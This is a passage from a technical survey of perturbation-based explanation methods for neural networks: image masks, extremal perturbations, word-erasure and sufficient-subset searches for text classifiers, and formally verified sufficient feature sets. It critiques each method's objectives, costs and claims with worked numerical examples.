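The result of gradient descent can depend on the starting mask. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs, either of which is enough for "dog", like A and B in the toy network. Let the score be a + b − ab, where a and b are the dogs' mask values, and let the search minimise the score plus a penalty of 0.1 for each dog erased. If the search starts with both dogs kept, the total is 1. Erasing a little of either dog adds to the penalty without lowering the score, so the search stays there. If it starts with both dogs erased, the total is 0.2. Restoring a little of either dog would raise the total, so the search stays there and returns the correct answer.

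In *Supplementary Materials for “Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation”*, Fong and Vedaldi report starting the search from random masks and from masks filled with 0, 0.5 or 1. They got the best results by starting with a blurred disc in the centre of the photograph, just large enough to cause 99% of the fall in score caused by blurring the whole photograph. If no disc was large enough, they started with the whole photograph blurred. The disc suits ImageNet, where a large object often sits in the middle. An object near the edge needs a much larger disc, which leaves more blur to remove during the search.

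More iterations do not necessarily make up for a poor starting mask. *SSplain* (2025) explains a classifier for retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of premature babies. Masks that started with everything kept took 400 iterations, compared with 50 for masks that started from the brightness of the image, yet they were less sparse and less smooth in the example images.

Some searches fail even with a good start. Fong and Vedaldi show a mask for "picket fence" that highlights grass, and a hard-to-read photograph of a holster for which the optimisation became numerically unstable on several networks. They also judged by eye that deletion gave better maps than preservation. They reason that a photograph nearly always has some evidence to remove, whereas a preservation test may have to raise a low score, which is hard to do without artefacts.

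### Fixing the area

The 2017 objective adds together a probability, a number of cells and a sum of cubed differences. Fong and colleagues object that these quantities are "not commensurate", meaning they have no common unit. Different weights give different masks, and the objective provides no way to tell which is better. Suitable weights also depend on the size of the mask. When Fong and Vedaldi masked layers inside a network, they used a λ₁ of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for a mask of 112 by 112 cells and 10⁻² for one of 7 by 7.

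Fong and colleagues instead let the tester fix the mask's area. The program looks for the mask that covers a chosen fraction a of the photograph and gives the highest class score when everything outside it is blurred. They call the result an extremal perturbation. The class score is the network's raw output before it is converted to a probability. The same method works for deletion.

"Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks" holds the mask's area at a chosen fraction a of the image. It sorts the mask values from lowest to highest and compares them with a list of zeros followed by ones, in which a fraction a of the entries are ones. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences. With five cells and a = 0.4, the target is (0, 0, 0, 1, 1), and a mask with the sorted values (0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9) gets a penalty of 0.34. A mask of 0.4 everywhere gets 1.2, although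 the 2017 size term would penalize both masks equally because their values have the same total. Only a mask with two ones and three zeros gets 0. Sorting discards the positions, so the program can put the two ones wherever they help the score most.

This penalty has a weight too, but its exact value should matter little once it is large enough. Fong and colleagues start the weight at 300 and double it twice during the search, so that the mask ends up very close to the required area.

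Fong and colleagues also replaced the smoothness term with masks that are smooth by construction. Ordinary smoothing averages each cell with its neighbours, which turns an isolated 1 in the row (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) into (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0), so no cell keeps its part of the photograph intact. Max-convolution multiplies each value by a factor that shrinks with distance, then takes the largest product at every position. With factors of 1 for the cell itself and 0.5 for its neighbours, the same row becomes (0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0), which has soft edges but keeps the centre at 1. Because a plain maximum passes the gradient to only one cell, they use a weighted average that lies close to the maximum.

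Finally, the program learns separate masks for 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the photograph, using 1,600 steps for each, and reports the smallest area whose score reaches a threshold. By default the threshold is the score of the unaltered photograph. At 5%, the masks kept parts such as the fretboard of a banjo or the tusk of an elephant, while at 20% they kept more of the object.

A tester using Fong and colleagues' method still has to choose the threshold, the areas, the strength of the blur and the width of the smoothing, so it is too strong to say, as they do, that the method removes all tunable hyperparameters from the optimisation. But unlike a λ₁ of 10⁻⁴, an area of 10% means the same thing for two photographs or two networks. Sarpong and Commey agree that fixing the area avoids sensitivity to λ, and add that the resulting masks are easier to interpret. Fong and colleagues support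 the claim of greater stability mainly with side-by-side pictures, and also with better results in the pointing game, which tests whether a map's peak falls on the object.

*Extremal Contours* (2025) replaces the grid of mask values with a smooth closed curve and adjusts the area weight automatically during the search. It can also aim for a fixed area. In a sweep over target areas, smaller regions preserved the network's internal representation less well, as expected.

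### Would a smaller mask do?

Fong and colleagues claim that any mask smaller than the one the sweep returns fails to reach the threshold, because the returned mask is extremal. They conclude that a single mask describes a whole family of erasures.

The claim follows from the definition. If the program has the best mask for every possible area, and the best masks below 20% all fall short, then every mask below 20% falls short. In practice, neither condition holds.

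The sweep tests only six areas. When it returns 20%, it has not tested any area between 10% and 20%, a gap of about 5,000 pixels in a 224 by 224 photograph. Gradient descent may also miss the best mask at a given area, so a low score at 10% shows only that one search from one starting mask failed. The claim also covers only smooth masks and blur. Scattered pixels, or a region shown against grey instead of blur, might reach the threshold with a smaller area.

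The sweep establishes an upper limit on the size of the smallest sufficient mask. The tester can confirm that 20% of the photograph is enough by running the network once with the returned mask. Repeating the search at 12% and 15%, from several starting masks, would either lower the limit or make a smaller mask less plausible, though it could not rule one out.

### Does a larger region always score higher?

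The sweep also shows how the score changes as the preserved area grows. Fong and colleagues expected that hiding evidence would only lower the score, so the best mask for a larger area should score at least as high as the best mask for a smaller one. They checked this for all areas below the smallest successful one, and it held for 98.45% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images.

This result is limited in three ways. With the six areas above, an image that reaches the threshold at 5% or 10% has at most one smaller area, so there is nothing to compare and it passes automatically. The check also leaves out areas beyond the threshold, where extra content is more likely to lower the score. Finally, it compares only masks that the program chose to raise the score as far as possible, so it does not show that adding an arbitrary piece of the photograph never lowers the score.

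Revealing more of an image can lower the class score. For a photograph of a porcupine, Fong and colleagues found that preserving about 15% of the image gave a higher score than preserving all of it. Fong and Vedaldi had earlier found that blurring a box around the back bumper in a photograph of a truck raised the truck's probability from 0.717 to 0.850.

The default threshold relies on this effect. If erasing content always lowered the score, no partial mask could match the unaltered photograph's score, and the sweep would never succeed. When a region covering 10% of the photograph matches it, the erased 90% either added nothing, contained evidence against the class, or turned into evidence for the class when blurred. Repeating the test with a replacement other than blur helps to distinguish the last possibility from the others. To find how much of the photograph is needed to nearly preserve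 the score, a tester can set the threshold at, say, 90% of the original score.

### Predicting the mask with a second network

Dabkowski and Gal criticise masks learned one photograph at a time as slow, blurry and overfitted to the photograph. They instead trained a second network to predict a mask in one pass. It receives a photograph and the name of a class, and its training minimises

λ₁ · TV(m) + λ₂ · average(m) − log f(region kept) + λ₃ · f(region erased)^λ₄

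where TV(m) is the total variation. The third term is small when the selected region alone is enough for the class. The fourth is small when erasing the region destroys the class, so the loss combines preservation and deletion. Dabkowski and Gal set λ₃ to 5 and λ₄ to 0.3. An exponent below 1 keeps up the pressure when the probability is already small. Lowering it from 1% to 0.1% reduces the loss by 0.63, compared with 0.045 if the exponent were 1.

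The paper gives λ₁ as 10 and λ₂ as 10⁻³, but these values seem inconsistent with its own formulas. One hard step between neighbouring mask values would add a penalty of 10, while keeping the entire photograph would add only 0.001, so training would favour masks that keep everything. The two weights were probably swapped in print, or the program scales the terms differently.

The masking network extracts features with a ResNet-50 that was trained on ImageNet and then frozen, and further layers turn these features into a mask. In early attempts, the network ignored the class name and always selected the most prominent object. Dabkowski and Gal solved this by giving it a false class 30% of the time and applying only the area penalty then, so that an empty mask was the best response. They also varied the replacement at random, using blur half the time and a random colour with noise otherwise,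 which made the masks less likely to depend on one kind of replacement.

After training, the network processes more than 100 photographs a second, but each classifier needs its own masking network, trained on 250,000 images.

A masking network might also mark where the object is whether or not the classifier uses that region, a problem that doesn't arise when the mask is learned directly. The frozen ResNet-50 makes this more likely, because it already recognises ImageNet's classes and Dabkowski and Gal used it even when the classifier was the much older AlexNet. However, the masks did differ between classifiers, with larger regions for AlexNet, and a masking network trained from scratch on small images also produced clear masks. Dabkowski and Gal still concede that their network may have biases of its own, and they leave the question open. Anyone using predicted masks can check each one with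 only two runs of the classifier, one with the region kept and one with it erased.

### A mask value for every colour

Wagner and colleagues give every pixel three mask values, one each for red, green and blue, because a grid of 784 soft patches cannot show whether a network relies on a thin wire or on the colour yellow. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels therefore has 150,528 mask values, nearly 200 times as many as in the 2017 mask. They replace erased values with the average of the training data, which looks grey.

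A mask with so many free values would normally be prone to artefacts. To limit them, Wagner and colleagues restrict how units inside the network can respond, instead of smoothing the mask or using a coarse grid. A unit may respond to the masked photograph no more strongly than it did to the original, and only in the same direction. The program enforces this by discarding the parts of the gradient that would push a unit past its limit, which leaves the network itself unchanged.

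The masks mostly follow edges, and they can follow a fence without including what lies behind it. They also show colour. In preservation tests, the explanations for school buses kept the yellow, while those for minivans consisted mainly of edges. This led Wagner and colleagues to the colour-swap test, in which the classifier misclassified most school buses but few minivans. The test included only 42 school buses and 21 minivans that had been classified correctly before the swap. But in each of 80 ImageNet classes, the swap made the classifier mislabel at least 75% of the images it had previously labelled correctly.

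Fine masks are most useful when the evidence is small. Wagner and colleagues compared their masks with lesions that experts had marked on 89 photographs of the retina. They counted a lesion as found if at least half of it overlapped the mask. They detected tiny red dots in 86% of the images that contained them, compared with 50% for an earlier method that used coarser maps. This agreement with the experts is evidence about the network only to the extent that the network relies on the same lesions.

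A colour mask can introduce a colour that was not in the photograph. For example, removing blue from a white patch leaves it yellowish. The limits on the units should reduce this effect, but a tester who finds that a class depends on yellow should confirm it by changing the colours of whole photographs, as Wagner and colleagues did.

Wagner and colleagues tried starting masks both with everything kept and with everything erased. Deleting from the intact photograph gave the finest masks and usually took the fewest steps, because only a few values had to change. But this starting point failed in the example with two dogs, so it is riskier for photographs with several copies of an object.

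### Searches and noise masks from 2026

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) also study the starting point in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*. They divide the photograph into 64 regions and search, without gradients, for the best set of exactly k regions to keep. For k = 8 there are about 4.4 billion sets, too many to try. The usual greedy search adds whichever region raises the score most at each step, so it can miss regions that help only in combination.

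Gu and colleagues' method, TRACE, samples sets of regions at random and runs the network on each. It then makes regions that appear often in the best sets more likely to be sampled in the next round. They describe the result as the best mask observed, "not a certified global optimum", which is a more accurate claim than the one made for extremal perturbations. TRACE can return this mask directly or pass it to a greedy search that ranks the remaining regions.

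Using TRACE as the starting point for the search modestly raised the insertion score, from 0.8407 to 0.8478, on photographs that a ResNet-101 classified correctly. This score averages the class probability as regions are added back in order of importance, and higher is better. The search also needed about 9% fewer runs of the network. But the deletion score, for which lower is better, worsened from 0.1301 to 0.1420. This is unsurprising because TRACE by default measures only how well the kept regions preserve the score. A simpler starting method from the same paper slightly lowered the insertion score on this network, so these results don't fully support the claim in the paper's title.

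The direct masks did better in a different test. Gu and colleagues took questions about photographs that two multimodal language models had answered wrongly, and searched for a set of regions that would let the model answer correctly when the rest was hidden. TRACE found such a set in 255 of 270 cases for one model and 288 of 300 for the other. Because the search targeted the correct answer, these high rates show that such a set usually exists, but they do not establish why the model went wrong on the full photograph.

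*Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (Formby, Wang and Smith, 2026) fills erased areas with random noise that has the same average and spread as the photograph. It also introduces masking during training, when the mask generator and the classifier are trained together so that the classifier learns to handle noisy inputs. On ImageNet, accuracy fell slightly, from 70.22% for an ordinary ResNet-18 to 69.76% for the jointly trained model on intact images and 68.02% on masked ones. On CIFAR-100, a set of tiny images, masking lowered accuracy from 75.47% to 67.04%.

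A mask can satisfy a size penalty by lowering every value to 0.5, which dims the whole picture and selects nothing. The sorted-area penalty of 2019 prevents this, and *EXP-CAM* prevents it with a term that is zero only when every value is 0 or 1. Formby and colleagues instead push the distribution of mask values towards a target with most of its weight near 0 and 1. The target has an average of about 0.29, but the masks in their ImageNet test averaged about 0.5, so other parts of the training must have pushed the average up. On medical scans with large black borders, the masks could meet the target by discarding the border, and they did little selection within the scan itself.

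Formby and colleagues argue that their masks are causally sufficient because the classifier makes its masked prediction from the masked image alone. That is true of the masked prediction, but the mask generator receives the whole photograph and trains alongside the classifier. The two could therefore learn to signal a class through the outline of the mask, whatever the kept pixels contain. The method also can't explain an already trained network, since it produces a new one.

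*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) learns a soft mask at full resolution for a network that is already trained. It fills the unselected regions with blur and "self-generated distractor content", which is a harder test than blur alone because the selected pixels have to preserve the output despite competing content. The paper sensibly claims only that the selected pixels are sufficient within the composite image used for the optimisation.

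### Running costs

| Method | Work for each photograph | Work beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding square, 28 × 28 positions | 784 runs | None |
| Fong and Vedaldi | 300 steps | None |
| Fong and colleagues, six areas | 9,600 steps | None |
| Dabkowski and Gal | One pass, over 100 photographs a second | Training on 250,000 images for each classifier |
| Gu and colleagues, TRACE with greedy search | About 3,600 to 4,000 runs | None |
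| Formby and colleagues | One pass | Training the classifier and mask generator together |

A step takes more computation and memory than a run, because the program also has to work backwards through the network. On one of the multimodal models, Gu and colleagues measured 7.2 GB of memory for TRACE and 35.2 GB for IGOS++, a method that optimises masks with gradients. Changes to save memory reduced the IGOS++ figure to 18.4 GB. The times per example were closer, at 15.8 seconds for TRACE and 22.0 seconds for IGOS++.

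Training a masking network is worthwhile only for large collections. Even one pass over its 250,000 training images requires about 350,000 runs of the classifier to compute the loss, a count that excludes the false classes because they need no runs. The 2017 method could process more than 1,000 photographs in that many steps. For a handful of photographs, the 2017 method takes less computation, and the tester can repeat it from several starting masks. The sweep over areas takes 32 times as much computation, which is reasonable when the tester needs to compare the size of regions across photographs or networks. If a model gives no access to gradients, the remaining options are a sliding square or a search like TRACE.

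## Finding the smallest set of words that changes or keeps a prediction

Gradient descent can improve an image mask because a region can be partly blurred. But a word is usually either in the text or out of it, so finding the smallest set of important words requires searching through combinations. Erasing one word at a time is the approach that takes the least computation.

### Scoring one word at a time

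Li and colleagues score a word by how much its erasure changes S = −log P, where P is the probability that the network gives the correct label. S is 0 when the network is certain of the correct label, and it grows as P falls. The printed formula is

importance = average of (S before erasure − S after erasure) / S before erasure

with the average taken over the test sentences that contain the word.

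Suppose that erasing a word lowers P from 0.9 to 0.1. S rises from 0.105 to 2.303, so the importance is about −20.9. If P falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the importance is about −2.3. The printed formula therefore gives a negative score to a word that helped the network. The paper's tables use the opposite sign, so "masterpiece" scores 104 and a negative score means that the network does better without the word. With that sign, the two examples score 20.9 and 2.3.

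Dividing by S causes a bigger problem than the sign does, because it inflates the scores of confident networks. Halving P always adds 0.693 to S, but the resulting score is 1.0 if P started at 0.5, 6.6 if it started at 0.9, and 69 if it started at 0.99. A single sentence could score 104 if P fell from 0.99 to about 0.35, but if P started at 0.5, it would have to fall to about 10⁻³² to give the same score.

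This affects the main comparison Li and colleagues draw from the scores. They trained three networks to sort sentences from film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive. The simplest was a recurrent neural network (RNN), which updates an internal state as it processes a sentence word by word. An LSTM adds gates that control what the state keeps, and a Bi-LSTM processes the sentence in both directions.

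| | Bi-LSTM | LSTM | RNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 52.6% | 50.1% | 45.3% |
| Score of "wonderful" | 9.5 | 3.3 | 0.70 |
| Score of "worst" | 7.7 | 4.7 | 0.97 |
| Score of "hated" | 6.6 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Score of "love" | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Score of "disaster" | 3.7 | 3.4 | 0.02 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the Bi-LSTM is the most sensitive to words that express sentiment and the RNN the least, presumably because gates help a network focus on such words. But the more accurate networks probably also gave the correct label a higher probability before any word was erased, which would raise their scores. For example, halving this probability gives a score of 9.5 if it starts at 0.93 and 0.70 if it starts at 0.37. The scores for "wonderful" could therefore differ this much even if erasing the word halved the probability in both the Bi-LSTM and the RNN, so relative scores can't show whether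 the gates matter.

Comparing networks by the change in log-odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), would be fairer. The log-odds fall by 4.4 when P drops from 0.9 to 0.1 and by 2.2 when it drops from 0.5 to 0.1, a ratio of 2 instead of 9. Hase and colleagues recomputed some of their own results in log-odds and found no notable change in how explanation methods compared. But they compared methods on the same networks, so differences in confidence between networks mattered less.

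### Words that make the prediction worse

Words that make the network less likely to predict the correct label have negative scores under the tables' sign convention. These scores cannot go below −1 because S cannot go below 0. The Bi-LSTM's lowest score was −0.90, for "revelatory" in "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", which the dataset labels as negative. Erasing the word therefore reduced S by 90%. If the network had given the correct label a probability of 0.01, the erasure would have raised that probability to 0.63.

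Li and colleagues use these words to look for systematic errors, and they identify four patterns:

- A sentiment word describes the film's content and not its quality, as when a film "evokes shame" among its characters.
- The context reverses the word's usual meaning, as in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer".
- The word describes something that did not happen, as in "i should be enjoying this", or the sentence is ironic.
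- The word belongs to a concession, as "revelatory" does.

Their lists also suggest a fifth pattern. Erasing "captivating" from "a captivating cross-cultural comedy of manners" improved the prediction (−0.76), even though the correct label is positive. This is probably because the dataset distinguishes positive from very positive, and "captivating" pushed the network towards the stronger label. A developer would need to fix this error of degree differently from a failure to understand irony.

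This kind of error analysis needs correct labels, so it works on a test set but not on new text. It also identifies only the word that caused the error, so a developer still has to write more sentences of the same type to find out whether the network fails on the whole pattern.

### The fewest words that flip the label

Because erasing one word at a time misses redundant words, Li and colleagues also search for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the label.

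They tested this on TripAdvisor hotel reviews that averaged 120 words. A review of that length has about 10³⁶ possible sets of words. Even checking every set of up to five words would take about 199 million runs of the classifier.

Li and colleagues avoid checking sets by training a second network, called a policy, to choose which words to remove. At each word, the policy takes the classifier's internal representation and outputs a probability, and the program removes the word with that probability. After going through the whole review, the program runs the classifier on the remaining words. The reward is 1/|D| if the label changed, where |D| is the number of removed words, and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning makes decisions that led to high rewards more likely, while the classifier stays fixed.

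Dividing the reward by |D| favours small sets, but it can also favour sets that often fail to flip the label. Suppose that removing two words flips the label half the time, while removing five always flips it. The average reward is 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.25 for removing two words and 1/5 = 0.2 for removing five, so training favours removing two, even though the goal is to flip the label. This problem arises when the policy cannot distinguish the reviews that need five words removed from those that need only two. A policy that could would average 0.35. A tester can find the failures by running the classifier once on each review after the words are removed.

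The policy's reward also falls by γ each time it switches between keeping and removing words within a sentence, which favours removing whole phrases. Removing three neighbouring words from the middle of a sentence takes two switches, while removing two separate words takes four. If both choices flip the label, removing the three-word phrase gives a higher reward whenever γ is above 1/12. The phrase may be easier to interpret, but it is not the smallest set of words that flips the label.

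Li and colleagues applied the method to two classifiers, a Bi-LSTM and a memory network, that predict a rating from 1 to 5 for a hotel's service, location, rooms or value. The memory network uses attention to select relevant words and sentences. They report that the Bi-LSTM needed more words removed and that the policy sometimes deleted passages about other aspects of the hotel. They take this as a sign that the memory network is the better model.

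The evidence is four example reviews for each classifier, with no average set size or rate of successful flips. The Bi-LSTM was also inaccurate, scoring 29.8% for rooms, 30.5% for value, 37.5% for service and 51.4% for location, below a simple model based on single words in all four cases. A network this inaccurate may well base its rating for rooms on a sentence about the staff. Deleting that sentence would then correctly show what the classifier relies on, even though the classifier is bad. Any change of label counts, so a set that moves a rating from 4 to 5 gets the same reward as one of the same size that moves it from 5 to 1.

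### Searching backwards for words that are enough

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, object that sets found by deletion depend heavily on the rest of the text and can be artefacts that are hard to interpret. They look for a sufficient input subset, a minimal set of words that keeps the score at or above a threshold τ when everything else is masked. This is a preservation test in which the tester chooses the required score instead of a penalty weight. The search has three steps:

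1. Start with the full text. Try masking each remaining word, and permanently mask the one whose loss leaves the highest score. Repeat until every word is masked, and record the order.
2. Starting from the fully masked text, put words back in reverse order, so that the last word masked returns first. Stop when the score reaches τ. The restored words are a sufficient subset.
3. Mask that subset in the original text and repeat the first two steps on the remaining words. Stop when those words together score below τ.

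For a text of 120 words, the first pass takes 120 + 119 + … + 1 = 7,260 runs, which is a lot for one explanation but far fewer than 199 million. A graphics processor can test all the candidates for a step at once, which leaves 120 batches to run in sequence.

The first step removes words until none are left, because the score can fall below τ and then rise above it again as it removes more words. Stopping the first time the score falls below τ would return an unnecessarily large set.

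Carter and colleagues prove that removing any single word from a subset found this way takes the score below τ. This is because the next word the search masked was the one whose removal lowered the score least, and removing it still took the score below τ, so removing any other single word would too. The proof does not cover removing two or more words at once, which could bring the score back up. It also does not show that the subset is the smallest possible, because the search follows only one sequence of removals.

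Suppose one word alone scores 0.88, three other words together score 0.9, and τ is 0.85. The search may mask the single word first because the other three keep the score slightly higher. It would then return the three-word subset and find the single word on the second pass.

The second pass can't find every alternative, because no two subsets in the collection may share a word. In the toy network, where C is needed together with A or B, the first pass might return {B, C}. That leaves only A, which scores 0, so the search stops without reporting {A, C}. Carter and colleagues guarantee that masking the whole collection lowers the score below τ, which holds here even though the collection doesn't include A.

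The method returns nothing if the model's score for the fully masked text already reaches τ. Carter and colleagues regard such a label as a default that many inputs would receive, and argue that no particular part of the text explains it.

They tested the method on an LSTM that predicts a beer's aroma rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, from a written review. For strongly positive reviews, they set the threshold τ to 0.85. They masked a word by replacing its embedding with the average embedding of the vocabulary, which changed the prediction less than using a zero embedding or removing the word did. For comparison, they ranked the words with other methods and applied step 2 to each ranking, so that every resulting set reached the threshold.

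| Ranking method | Median share of the text needed | Largest share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Backward selection | 3.9% | 17.3% |
| Masking one word at a time | 5.1% | 18.3% |
| LIME | 7.2% | 84.0% |
| Integrated Gradients | 7.7% | 89.7% |

Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. Both it and LIME sometimes needed most of the review, which backward selection never did. Masking one word at a time came close to backward selection with a small fraction of the computation, so it is a sensible method to try first when compute is limited, at least on texts where redundancy is not a serious problem.

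Carter and colleagues also compared the subsets with sentences that people had marked as being about aroma. Those sentences alone often did not preserve the network's prediction. In one review, the LSTM's predicted rating fell from 0.93 to about 0.62 when it received only the marked sentences. An explanation that matches human judgement can therefore be wrong about what the network relies on.

Sufficient subsets can also reveal differences between networks of similar accuracy. Carter and colleagues trained a convolutional network on the same reviews and found that subsets sufficient for one network usually fell short of the threshold in the other. Some of the convolutional network's subsets were just "delicious" or "very nice", which could describe taste or appearance, while the LSTM's more often included combinations such as "complex aroma". This suggests that the convolutional network might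 confuse one aspect of a beer with another. However, masking about 96% of a review creates a very unfamiliar input, so a confident prediction from the few remaining words does not prove that the network relied on them in the full review.

### Which search finds the best set?

Hase and colleagues compared search methods, giving most of them a fixed budget of about 1,000 forward and backward passes combined through the network per explanation. Each method had to select words that minimized sufficiency or maximized comprehensiveness, averaged over several set sizes. They erased words by blocking attention to them.

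One baseline, random search, draws random sets of the allowed size and keeps the best. The paper's own method, parallel local search, starts from ten random sets and gives each a tenth of the budget. At each step it proposes a nearby set it has not tried, usually by swapping one selected word for an unselected one. It moves to the new set only if the score improves.

These are the results for BERT on BoolQ, the dataset of yes-or-no questions, in percentage points:

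| Method | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel local search | −1.2 | 72.8 |
| Random search | −0.6 | 55.8 |
| LIME | 2.2 | 52.0 |
| Ordered search, guided by LIME | 0.1 | 51.6 |
| Taylor search, guided by gradients | 6.0 | 46.3 |
| Gradient search | 5.1 | 30.0 |
| Anchors | 12.0 | 29.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 20.8 | 16.8 |

Anchors searches for a set of words that nearly always preserves the prediction when the other words vary at random. Gradient search resembles Fong and Vedaldi's method but samples masks of 0s and 1s.

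Parallel local search was the only method that consistently beat random search across the datasets. It also led on BoolQ for networks with counterfactual training, which includes partly erased texts in the training data. But on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, LIME had higher comprehensiveness for these networks, at 28.6 compared with 27.0.

The established methods score poorly partly because of how the comparison is designed. Random search and parallel local search directly optimise the measure used for the ranking, whereas LIME fits a linear model to the network's outputs and Integrated Gradients never tests a set of words while calculating its scores. The results show which method is best at finding a high-scoring set, but that set may not be a better account of how the network processes the full text. Random search is still worth including as a baseline, since several more elaborate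 methods scored low and it needs no gradients and very little code.

When limited to only 250 passes for each set size, parallel local search still led on BoolQ, with a comprehensiveness of 54.9. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset with texts averaging about 280 words, it scored 25.8, behind random search at 29.1 and LIME at 33.9. LIME still had about 1,000 passes, but it can produce sets of every size from a single ranking. Hase and colleagues suggest LIME when a tester has little computing time, wants sets of many sizes and cares about comprehensiveness.

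On very short film reviews, Hase and colleagues compared the searches with the true optimum. Trying every set gave a comprehensiveness of 56.29, while parallel local search reached 56.28, random search 56.11 and LIME 52.42. This is weaker evidence for parallel local search than it seems, because a text of ten tokens has at most 252 sets of any given size, and a search with 1,000 passes that never repeats a set can try them all. For a text of several hundred words, nobody knows how far the best set found is from the true optimum.

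The time needed is manageable for a few texts but not for a large collection. On Evidence Inference, a dataset with medical texts of nearly 500 words, parallel local search took five hours to explain 500 texts at one set size on a single GPU, or about 36 seconds each. LIME took half as long.

Hase and colleagues discuss an objection by De Cao and colleagues that even the smallest set that preserves a prediction can be a misleading explanation. The example is a network that decides whether a sequence of digits has more 8s than 1s. When a sequence has more 8s, keeping a single 8 preserves the answer, even though the network counted every 8 and every 1. Hase and colleagues reply that the search has done what the tester asked, and that the fault lies in the objective. The reply is fair, but a small sufficient set can still leave out much of what the network used.

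### Proving that a set is enough

Each of these searches tests a set with a particular way of erasing the rest. A set that is enough when the other words have average embeddings might not be enough when they have zeros. Formal methods remove this uncertainty by proving that the prediction holds for a whole range of values. A set S is provably sufficient for an input x if

the network gives x′ and x the same class whenever x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every i in S, and |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every other i

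where ε sets how far the other features may move. No number of test runs could establish this, because there are infinitely many such inputs.

The guarantee depends heavily on ε. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.25, a black pixel may become dark grey but not white. The pixels outside S keep much of their content, so the proof doesn't cover erasing them. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021) applies the same idea to text by letting the embeddings of the other words move within a limited range. A small range might cover replacing a word with a close synonym but not removing the word. *VeriX* (2022) explains that older formal definitions let the other features take any value. This gives a much stronger guarantee but is harder to satisfy.

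The usual search starts with every feature in S, the set of fixed features, and tries to free them one at a time. For each feature, it calls a verifier, a program that tries either to prove that the prediction cannot change or to find an input that changes it. If the verifier finds a proof, the feature stays free. Otherwise it remains in S.

If the verifier always reaches an answer, the resulting set is minimal in a stronger sense than Carter and colleagues could prove. Freeing more features only adds to the inputs that the proof must cover, so if S is not sufficient without feature i, no smaller subset of S that also lacks i is sufficient. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) can therefore define minimality by removing one feature at a time, while *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) defines it by ruling out every smaller subset of S. The two definitions agree here, although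 they can differ in an ordinary erasure test.

A minimal set may not be the smallest one, because the result depends on the order in which the search tries the features. Finding the smallest set is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for general networks, according to *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*. Σ₂ᵖ problems involve deciding whether some choice works in every case, and computer scientists believe the hardest of them are harder than NP-complete problems. Even a single call to the verifier can take exponential time, so practical programs set a time limit.

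*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) shows how time limits affect the result. In their example, a small network classifies breast tumours from nine features. The standard search freed features 1 to 5 and 8. It kept feature 6 because the verifier found an input that changed the prediction, but it kept 7 and 9 only because the verifier ran out of time. A reader given only the explanation {6, 7, 9} would not know that features 7 and 9 might be unnecessary.

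De Palma and colleagues therefore report the unresolved features separately and let them vary in later calls along with the features already freed. This makes it easier for the verifier to find inputs that change the prediction. In the example, the search found such inputs for features 6, 8 and 9 and left only feature 7 unresolved.

They also sped up the search by reusing work from one verifier call in the next, since successive calls differ in only a few free features. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) likewise treats the search as a set of closely related calls. The table shows the average times that De Palma and colleagues measured for handwritten digits of 784 pixels each.

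| Non-linear units in the network | ε | Pixels not freed | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 71 | 21 seconds |
| 100 | 0.2 | 83 | 48 seconds |
| About 24,600 | 0.25 | 255 | 10 minutes |
| About 230,000 | 0.25 | 457 | 74 minutes |

The first two rows use the standard definition and average over 100 images. The last two use the new definition and average over only 10 and 3 images. On the largest network, the search under the standard definition took about four hours per image and found no inputs that changed the prediction. Under the new definition, the proof required 457 pixels, or 58% of the image, to stay fixed. The search found inputs that changed the prediction for 207 of these pixels and left about 249 unresolved, so more than half might not have been needed. A set that large gives little idea of what the network relied on, although the pixels with known counterexamples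 are more informative. The two larger networks had also been trained to be easy to verify, so an ordinary network of the same size would probably be harder to verify.

Another approach is to restrict the type of network. A neural additive model passes each feature through its own small network and adds up the results. This makes the smallest set much easier to find, because the most that changing one feature can weaken the prediction does not depend on the other features. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) studies provable explanations for these models, and *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* extends the question to versions in which features interact.

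Suppose that a yes-or-no prediction has a margin of 1.0, and that freeing four features could reduce it by up to 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8. Freeing the three least harmful features uses 0.6 of the margin and leaves only one feature to keep. A search that frees the most harmful feature first can then free only the 0.1 feature, so it has to keep the other two. Both sets of kept features are minimal, but only the first is the smallest possible. In a general network, the harm from freeing one feature depends on which others are free, so sorting the features by harm does not work.

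These methods are still far from covering the models that most testers want to explain. De Palma and colleagues ran their main experiments only on image classifiers with ReLU units, which are simple non-linear units that are easier to verify. They expect that text may require substantial changes because words are discrete. For a text model like BERT, a practical alternative is to find a set with parallel local search or backward selection, then rerun the network with several replacements for the other words. These reruns can show that a set is not enough to keep the prediction, but they cannot prove that it is enough, because they cover only some of the possible replacements.

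## Erasing parts of a language model's prompt or reasoning

The searches for small sets of words assume a classifier with a fixed list of labels. A language model that writes its answers has no such list, and because it usually picks words partly at random, it may phrase the same answer differently on each run. A tester can compute how likely the model is to write the original answer word for word, or run the model many times and count how often it reaches that answer in any wording.

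The probability of a fixed answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Testers take the logarithm because this product is tiny for a long answer:

log p(answer | prompt) = sum of log p(token | prompt, earlier tokens of the answer)

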